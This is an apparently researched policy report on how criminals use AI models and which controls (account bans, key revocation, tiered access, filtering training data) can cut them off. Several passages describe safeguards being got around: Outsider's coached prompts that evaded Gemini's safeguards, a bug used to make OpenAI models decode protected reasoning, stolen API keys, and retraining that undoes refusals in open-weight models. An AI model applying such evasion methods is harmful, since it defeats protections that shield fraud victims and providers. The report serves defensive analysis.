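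Forum members turned to mainstream models instead. From late 2024, they complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method that works once keeps working, but found them slower and much less capable. These shortcomings may be due as much to their computers as to the models, since the best open-weight models need expensive hardware.

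Forum users also actively trade accounts for the main chatbots, partly because they quickly reach their usage limits. Muncaster reports that stolen and jailbroken access made up most of what Halcyon found for sale, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents. At that price, an account can cost less to replace than a domain name. Scammers have also entered this trade, and the Cambridge researchers saw a notable increase in sellers offering fake access to Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

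Since January 2026, forum members have widely adopted Claude for programming, as lawful businesses have. They mostly use it for routine code that any online business might need. A booter operator who has Claude write a customer login page needs no criminal AI service, and the AI company has little reason to refuse the request.

### Outsider Enterprise

Outsider was a phishing kit that a group based in China had sold since July 2023. It cost $88 a week or $200 a month through an automated shop on Telegram. The Hacker News (2026) describes five groups with different jobs:

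- Developers supplied the software and more than 290 templates for fake websites.
- Data brokers supplied lists of people to target.
- Spammers provided the tools for sending text messages in bulk.
- A theft group helped turn stolen card details into money and launder it.
- A Telegram group recruited members and helped them work together.

AI was used in only one step, writing the code for a web page. Outsider's operators gave customers instructions, including a tutorial video, for getting Google's Gemini or another model to write it, and worded the requests to evade the model's safeguards. The customer then pasted the code into Outsider, whose own software turned the page into a working phishing site that captured whatever the victim typed, including one-time codes.

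Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* reports that generating sites with Gemini gave customers many more designs than the templates alone. A new design may help a site avoid filters that recognize old ones, or imitate a company the templates don't cover. But a customer who lost access to Gemini could use another model or go back to the templates.

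In June 2026, Google sued the unnamed operators of Outsider, and the FBI seized much of their infrastructure. Google said the suit was its first legal action over the use of Gemini to scam American consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* calls Outsider an "AI-powered cybercrime network" and links it to 9,000 fake websites and 2.5 million text messages sent to Android users in two weeks.

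Estimates of the damage differ enormously. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google puts the losses in the millions of dollars but gave no figure in its legal complaint. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that the FBI estimates $1.9 billion in losses and nearly 3.9 million stolen cards. That is about $490 a card, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by an assumed average loss.

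Neither estimate measures what the AI contributed. The FBI's estimate covers everything Outsider's customers did over almost three years, and neither Google nor the FBI has said how many of the 9,000 websites used code from an AI model. Calling the whole network AI-powered therefore goes beyond the evidence.

The seizures also targeted inputs that any phishing kit needs. According to CyberScoop, authorities seized the domains of the main administrative servers, thousands of phishing domains, an online storefront and roughly $100,000 from payment wallets, the price of about 500 monthly subscriptions. The FBI used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to collect information about the service's customers. The bot that sold licenses later went offline, according to The Hacker News.

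### How much do criminals use AI services?

Halcyon examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Muncaster reports this as an increase of more than 3,810%.

That is a count of posts, many of them presumably advertisements, and it doesn't show how many people bought or used anything. A seller with an automated account can post the same offer hundreds of times. The percentage also depends heavily on the first month's count. If that month had had 200 posts instead of 38, the increase would have been 643%. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, so it benefits when the threat looks large.

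Free trial versions, tiered prices and Telegram bots that handle sales and customer service are more convincing signs of a developed market. Kaiser points out that these sellers advertise through several channels, so a seller who loses a website can keep selling through a bot or a forum thread.

The Cambridge data also show more talk about AI. The researchers' keyword search found 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to early December 2025, and 175,290 when they extended it to July 10, 2026. If both searches covered the same forums, the average rose from about 2,600 threads a month in the first period to about 11,000 in the added months. But most of these threads have little to do with crime, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt". In the first sample, an automated classifier marked only 2,603 threads as about AI-assisted coding or hacking, and roughly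 a fifth of those were irrelevant.

What people wrote in the threads is more informative than how many there were. The researchers analyzed 3,203 threads from the first period and 575 from the second, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*:

- AI mostly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners struggled to get anything useful from it.
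- No serious malware for sale had a language model built into it.
- Almost nobody discussed using AI agents to run booters or botnets.
- The clearest uses were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which earned little per victim or page and already relied on automation.

Even in these trades, users did a lot of the work by hand. Since January 2026, people have often complained that they finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

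The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from forums anyone can join. Skilled criminals may work in closed groups, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that earlier innovations soon produced guides and tools for sale on the same forums, and they would expect the same if AI were transforming cybercrime. That argument is reasonable for trades that still use forums, but weaker for those that have moved to Telegram. Outsider sold its kit and coordinated its members on Telegram, so a study of forums could easily have missed one of the largest known cases.

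## What can be cut off when a criminal service runs on a company's hosted model?

A wrapper service depends on an AI company for every answer it sells. A booter that lost its PayPal account could keep attacking for customers who had already paid, but a wrapper service stops when the AI company closes its account, and stays down until the operator finds another. AI companies closed very large numbers of accounts in 2026, but how much crime this prevented is much less clear, partly because the companies' most detailed figures concern rival AI laboratories rather than criminals.

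### Five controls and their counterparts

Someone who signs up for an API-hosted model meets the provider's controls in roughly this order:

1. The provider checks the customer's identity and means of payment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the most common routes to a fraudulent account.
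2. Software monitors the customer's requests and blocks some of them. Investigators then review suspicious activity and try to work out who is behind it, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes.
3. The provider closes accounts that break its rules, along with others it can link to them.
4. If a criminal is using an honest customer's key, the provider revokes the key and the customer has to get a new one.
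5. The provider passes what it has learned to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

Each of these has a rough counterpart in card payments.

| AI company's control | Counterpart in card payments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment check | Acquiring bank's check on a new merchant | The AI company isn't liable for the customer's chargebacks |
| Monitoring of requests | Chargeback counts and test purchases | The AI company can read what the customer asks for |
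| Account closure | Closure of a merchant account | The customer has no held-back revenue to lose |
| Key revocation | Cancellation of a stolen card | A thief's requests can be hard to tell from the customer's own |
| Reports to other companies | Card networks' list of expelled merchants | Sharing is largely voluntary |

Liability gives a bank more reason than an AI company to drop a criminal customer. A bank that keeps a fraudulent merchant may have to cover its chargebacks and pay Visa's fines, while an AI company earns money from a criminal's requests and has no card network to fine it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing customers who were copying its models, and that the company acknowledged doing nothing would have been easier.

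### What the requests reveal

A bank sees the price, the merchant and a category code, and pharmacies learned to falsify the code. A criminal has to show the AI company his request to get an answer, but he can make the request look innocent.

Anthropic gives the example of a request that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

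Patterns across accounts are also useful because criminal requests are rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them come from criminals. If its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 900 criminal requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged requests would be criminal, too few to justify closing an account automatically after a single flag.

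### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

A criminal can avoid the identity check by using an account that has already passed it. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected credentials that customers had left exposed on public websites. The group used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and resold the access.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three roles. Creators wrote the software that made the abuse possible. Providers adapted the software and supplied it to users, often at several price levels. Users mostly made sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented.

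Microsoft revoked the group's access and added safeguards, according to Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. In December 2024 it also sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and others in the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details. One sender described a proxy server that forwarded requests using stolen keys and had more than 3,500 users. The sender was accusing other people, so the number may be exaggerated.

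In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the service and the members' reaction shows a strong deterrent effect. The members' quarrel resembles the one that followed the police operation against LockBit, and people who inform on each other will presumably find it harder to work together. But Microsoft doesn't report how many stolen keys were in use before and after the seizure, so its claim of deterrence relies on what members wrote.

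Revoking a stolen key helps only if the provider notices the theft quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If an operator needs a day to find another key, a service would run 95% of the time with keys that last three weeks and half the time with keys that last one day.

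Replacement credentials may be easy to find. One of the same suspected affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, though most of those probably had nothing to do with AI.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens was a phishing service that launched in February 2026 and used AI mainly after the break-in. Customers joined through Telegram for $1,500 and then paid $500 a month, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*. Tycoon 2FA had charged $350 a month with no mention of an entry fee. A typical attack went as follows:

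1. The customer sent the victim an email on one of 44 themes, such as an invoice or a shared file.
2. The criminal started a real sign-in of the kind meant for smart TVs and printers, which produces a short code.
3. The victim entered the code on the real sign-in page and unknowingly approved the criminal's session.
4. AI tools summarized and translated the victim's email. They looked for invoices, wire transfers and employees who could move money.
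5. The service suggested whom to impersonate and helped write the message.

Microsoft says that EvilTokens cut the time criminals need to go through an inbox this way from days or weeks to minutes. Microsoft also linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organizations. The number of these break-ins that led to successful fraud is unknown.

An AI company would have had trouble recognizing some of these requests, because an accountant might also ask a chatbot to find unpaid invoices. An account used to read the mail of hundreds of unrelated businesses would stand out more, but an operator could spread the work over many accounts.

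Microsoft reported EvilTokens to London's Metropolitan Police in August. It also sued alongside Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that shares security information among health organizations. The court order let Microsoft seize 50 websites, and the operation disabled more than 150 additional domains. CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* lists Cloudflare, OpenAI, the cloud host Railway and TRM Labs among the companies that took part. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced the takedown jointly with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. On September 11, police arrested two alleged operators, men aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Police released both on bail.

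OpenAI's contribution is hard to judge. A Microsoft spokesperson called OpenAI "an important partner" and told Greig that EvilTokens used several AI models, but declined to name the other AI platforms. OpenAI may have closed accounts, supplied records that helped identify the operators, or both.

Closing the OpenAI accounts alone might not have disabled the AI features. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. The small wrapper services that failed when OpenAI retired its Davinci models may have earned too little to make switching worthwhile. EvilTokens charged far more, so its operators would have had more reason to connect another company's model or a public one.

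Little is known about the aftermath, and Microsoft had apparently published no count of new break-ins by early December. It believes other people may have supported the service. Customers may also have kept access to some inboxes, because that access could survive a password change unless someone ended the sessions separately. Even if break-ins did fall, it would be hard to credit the AI companies in particular, because the operation also hit the websites and the suspected operators at about the same time.

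### How quickly do banned customers return?

The best evidence on replacement accounts comes from disputes over distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit competitors from distilling theirs.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers who ran networks of such accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

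When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Just Security reports that this happened "within hours", but Anthropic's announcement gives no timeframe. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese distillation of AI models describes software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. China's Ministry of Commerce said the US allegations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

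A network of this size can survive steady bans. If a provider closes 1,000 of the 20,000 accounts each day and the reseller opens 1,000 new ones, the network stays the same size. At 10 cents each, the lowest price Halcyon found for a stolen ChatGPT account, replacing all 20,000 would cost $2,000. Accounts with paid access would presumably cost more.

OpenAI described a faster campaign in September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators tricked its models into revealing protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the timeline:

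- On July 1, OpenAI saw the first low-level activity.
- On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users.
- By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it had "fully disrupted" the campaign.

The 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious prompts each, so a limit on requests per account would have caught few of them. OpenAI linked a core group to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link. It banned the accounts, tightened its signup controls and shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also fixed the bug that had let users copy encrypted reasoning into another conversation and have the model decode it there. The fix may have been more effective than the bans, because it applied to new accounts too. The number of banned users who came back is unknown.

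The alleged operators in both cases were well-funded companies that needed enormous numbers of answers. A phishing gang needs far fewer accounts and has less money to replace them, so a ban might keep it out for longer. But it sends fewer requests, which makes it harder for the provider to notice. It also doesn't have to build its own network if it can buy access from a reseller, as the unrelated customers in Anthropic's example did.

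There is little evidence about ordinary criminals. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, after a tip from WhatsApp. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the group used ChatGPT to create fake personas, write messages to victims, and keep records of its workers' debts and fines. OpenAI also took the sensible precaution of making it harder for the group to open new accounts, but there is no public information on how long this kept the scammers out or whether they switched to another chatbot.

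### Limiting what any account can get

By October 2026, Anthropic had turned to measures that would also work against replacement accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that these had reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90–99%. 许 describes several of them:

- API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with certain new models, which blocks one way of extracting the reasoning.
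- Software blocks attempts to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Its figures can't be used to separate the effect of these bans from that of the other measures. But bans alone had not solved the problem in February, so the restrictions on every account probably caused much of the improvement. PayPal could freeze booter sellers' accounts but had no similar way to make its payments less useful for buying attacks.

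The 90–99% reduction is the clearest before-and-after result any AI company has published on these controls, although the figure comes from Anthropic itself. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that it measures the reasoning text distillers extracted. The damage to the distillers may be much smaller. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%. Distillers can also switch to another company's model, which is why Anthropic urged other providers to adopt similar defenses.

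The nearest equivalent for crime is a model that refuses harmful requests from everyone. Forum members' complaints that ways around the safeguards usually stopped working within a week suggest that the safeguards do hinder them. But restrictions on all customers are harder to apply to crime than to distillation, because a provider can hide its model's reasoning with little effect on most customers but can't stop all of them from writing login pages or summarizing email.

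### Tiered access

The same problem is more acute in security work, because a company that wants to fix a flaw in its software and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask for the same help. Tiered access is meant to help the company without helping the criminal. The public gets a model with strong safeguards, and users who pass a stricter know-your-customer check get more of its cyber capabilities.

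In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. In April, Anthropic had released an earlier version of Mythos only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 for security professionals who verify their identity.

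Like tiered access, Visa's rules for high-risk merchants imposed extra requirements where abuse was most likely. The two also have a similar weakness. Pharmacies hid behind accounts in other lines of business, and a criminal with a verified user's key could in principle get everything that user can. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for three weeks, which would have been much more serious if the key had opened a less restricted model.

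Some early evidence supports tiered access. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in its cases from December 2025 to August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. However, the public could use Fable for less than three months of that period. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it could only include misuse it had detected.

The same cases show how much criminals could do without the strongest models. Using generally available Claude models, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider in one attack. In another, they reached the data of roughly 200 of a software company's customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Restricting access to the strongest models may therefore prevent some new kinds of attack but do little about those already under way.

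### Why more bans can mean less success

*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (凤凰网, November 2026) reported that OpenAI was banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week, and that the rate had risen markedly over the summer. The increase could mean that OpenAI had become better at finding distillers, that more people were attempting distillation, or that the same ones kept coming back.

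Suppose 1,000 people abuse a model, and the company bans each of them once a week. If they all return under new names, it bans 52,000 accounts in a year and still has 1,000 abusers. If better identity checks kept half of them out from the start, the company would ban only 26,000 accounts, even though it had halved the number of abusers.

Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Such an analysis can show how criminals use AI, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how many attacks the bans prevented. Some owners may have given up, while others may have bought a new account the same day. A provider can partly distinguish these cases by checking whether the same payment details or request patterns reappear, but it can't tell whether someone has stopped or moved to another company's model.

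## What can be cut off when the model's weights are public?

Someone who loses access to ChatGPT or Claude can download an open-weight model and run it without an account. The model's weights are numbers stored in ordinary files, and once a person has those files, the model works without any contact with its developer. The developer can delete the download page or publish a safer version, but copies already downloaded keep working.

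*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. They can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. In AISI's hacking tests of two recent open models, refusals hardly interfered.

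An operator needs to download a model only once, so cutting off the download afterward does not stop them from using it. A counterfeit pharmacy, by contrast, needed its bank for every sale, so losing the bank hurt its business whenever it happened.

### What an operator still needs

The table rates an operator's inputs on the four properties of a chokepoint. The last three rows are based on what happened to booters, pharmacies and other older services.

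| Input | Suppliers | Cost of replacement | Time to replace | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model download | A few large sites, plus anyone with a copy | Usually free | Minutes to hours | The site, but only before the download |
| Processors for a small model | Any shop that sells gaming computers | The price of a graphics card | A day or so | Practically nobody |
| Processors for a very large model | Cloud companies and firms that host open models | Rent by the hour or the request | Probably under a day | The company that rents them out |
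| Website or chat bot | Many registrars and hosts, few big messaging apps | A few dollars | Minutes to hours | The registrar, host or app |
| Payments | Few banks for cards, none needed for cryptocurrency | Held-back revenue, or customers who won't use cryptocurrency | Days or weeks for a card account | The bank, payment company or exchange |
| Advertising | A few well-known forums and apps | Lost reputation and reach | Weeks or longer | The forum or app owner |

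Payments and advertising look like the best targets, although neither has much to do with AI. vDOS, a booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks), never made up for the loss of PayPal. One of the longest drops in booter attacks followed the closure of a forum section where booters advertised, though arrests may have contributed.

A criminal who runs a model for his own frauds needs only the model's files and processors, without the storefront, customer payments and advertising required to sell to strangers. Pressure on AI-based services could therefore push some of their customers to run models themselves. Members of cybercrime forums who tried this found the models slow and much less capable than commercial ones, so for now many customers may prefer to pay for a service.

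### Sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. These sites have rules for uploads and can remove a model or restrict who downloads it. In June 2022, for example, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J 6B further trained on posts from an abusive forum.

Removing a model from a site doesn't delete the copies that people have already made, and some of those copies are on the same site. Hugging Face hosts both the developer's page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and a duplicate of the model under another user's account. Posting the duplicate was not improper, but with it there, deleting the developer's page would not have removed the model from the site.

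A hosting site has little time to remove a model before people copy it. With a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a 12-gigabyte model takes under two minutes to download. If 1,000 people download a model on its first day and the site removes it that night, those 1,000 people can still upload it again.

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how quickly removed models reappear. Exact copies would be easy to count, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. But that count would miss altered copies, whose fingerprints differ, and would make removal look more effective than it is.

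Removal may still discourage beginners, much as the switch to Bitcoin did at vDOS, because they may give up if they can't find a model with an ordinary search. Removal would hardly slow an operator who sells to those beginners, since he has to find the model only once.

### Rented processors

The processors an operator needs depend mostly on the size of the model, because the parameters have to fit in memory:

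> memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One much-publicized criminal chatbot reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, which has about 6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires at least 18 data center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

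An operator who wants to run the largest models therefore usually has to rent computing power, and the cloud company could check his identity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so neither requirement was in force.

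Even if finalized, such a rule would miss most criminal services. It would not cover customers who present themselves as American. Its reporting duty applies to training a large model, but operators usually run models that someone else trained. Criminals can also buy identities, as the laundering service AudiA6 did, and an operator renting processors may need only one identity. Some would go to bulletproof hosts, which could rent processors from lawful companies and resell access to them.

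A cloud company also knows less about its customers than an AI company does. It can usually see how busy a rented processor is and how much data the processor sends, but not what people ask the model, so an operator with 18 processors would look much like a small startup.

Using a company that runs open models on its own servers is easier than renting processors. Many companies offer this service and charge by the request, and AISI used such companies for its tests. They can monitor requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But several of them may offer the same model, so an operator who loses one account can still use it through a competitor. By contrast, when OpenAI retired its Davinci models, operators had to find a different model.

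The requests are also cheap. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens (pieces of words) cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested. A $500 monthly subscription to the phishing service EvilTokens would have paid for about 420 of the DeepSeek runs.

### How quickly a cost barrier erodes

Some tasks are still expensive enough to put criminals off. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year:

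> cost after *t* years = cost now / 13^*t*

A task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and $0.59 in two. A gang that expects to earn $50 from each victim would lose money on the task now but would find it very profitable next year.

However, the rate slows over time. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after an AI model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the $100 task were at that later stage, it would cost about $21 next year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would bring the $100 down to $10–20 in one year and $1–4 in two. Even the slowest of these rates would remove most of the barrier within two years.

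The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so hacking costs may fall at a different rate. It also covers only the price of the AI. A fraudster still has to pay for domains, bulk messaging and help with cashing out, and nothing suggests that those costs fall 13-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. If that price fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $77 in October 2027.

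Falling hardware requirements would also weaken a know-your-customer rule that applied only to large rentals. Suppose the rule covers anyone who rents 16 or more processors, and a criminal service now needs 18. If next year's models do the same work with a fifth of the hardware, the service will need only four and can rent them unchecked. Eventually, it may not need to rent at all. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less.

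### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The full filter had two stages:

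1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Another AI model had compiled the list from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look.
2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so the extra computation is not much of a reason to avoid it.

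The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but they scored no better than chance on a biology test that kept them from comparing the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have typically failed within several hundred steps.

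That is a large improvement, but the attack was small for a criminal business. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. The study doesn't show how well the models would resist an attack a hundred times larger.

Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers included a passage containing the relevant dangerous information with the question. A different safeguard helped with this, but none of the defenses resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine without the model.

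These results may not carry over to most cybercrime. The tests measured knowledge of fairly specialized facts, which a developer can remove without damaging much else. Writing a phishing email and building the login page it leads to require only ordinary writing and programming.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking falls between the two because it builds on ordinary programming but also involves specialized techniques. In October 2026, Moonshot AI published a direct test of what filtering can do about hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

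According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this extra training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in a later stage of training and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets rewards for solving them. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It did not redo K3's initial training, which had presumably included plenty of text about hacking.

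The company then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the older K3 and a competing open model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
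|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Comparing two versions of the same model separates the effect of the removal from everything else that changed since K3. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The released model fails on 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. That difference would matter to an attacker who had to exploit one particular flaw, but most criminals can choose among many flaws, so an 81% success rate is enough for them.

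Operators could also use DeepSeek's open-weight model, which scored higher. They therefore lose very little when one developer holds back, much as a pharmacy could move to another bank. For filtering to work, every developer whose open models are near the top would have to cooperate.

Moonshot's more modest stated aim was to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking. By its account, K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than closed models released three months or more earlier. The company also sees a use for open models in defense, such as checking old code that nobody reviews. But a standard based on what closed models can do rises whenever they improve, so it can slow the spread of hacking skills to open models without setting an upper limit on those skills.

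The removal had a much smaller effect than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot may have filtered too late in training, or hacking may be too closely related to ordinary programming for any filter to separate them. A model trained from scratch without security material would help show which explanation is right, but training one at K3's size would be extremely expensive.

### How much protection does the lag give?

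If open models always trail the best closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare for the models criminals will be able to download next. Estimates of that time vary. In July 2026, AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks, while Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

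| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | General | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private questions | General | 8–10 months |

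The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because some of the questions end up in the models' training data. The real lag may therefore be longer than the usual estimates of four to seven months.

The lag was also substantial in the most demanding tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

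A weaker model can still succeed if its user keeps trying. The joint assessment also included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's true success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten similar targets once each has a 65% chance of getting into at least one. Real networks would be harder because the simulation had no defenders or alarms.

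The lag can also shrink quickly. Three months after K3, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's test, and Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own training. The Decoder wrote that K3's weak hacking results fit the allegation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. A model trained largely on another company's answers may learn little about subjects on which those answers are cautious. Stricter limits on distillation might then keep open models further behind, but they would not prevent gains that come from a company's own training.

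For many crimes, the lag between open and closed models doesn't matter because open models are already good enough. The Firefox attacks required only GLM-5.3, an open model, and the people on cybercrime forums who used Claude mostly wanted routine code.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders benefit from them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In his example, a ransomware group changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

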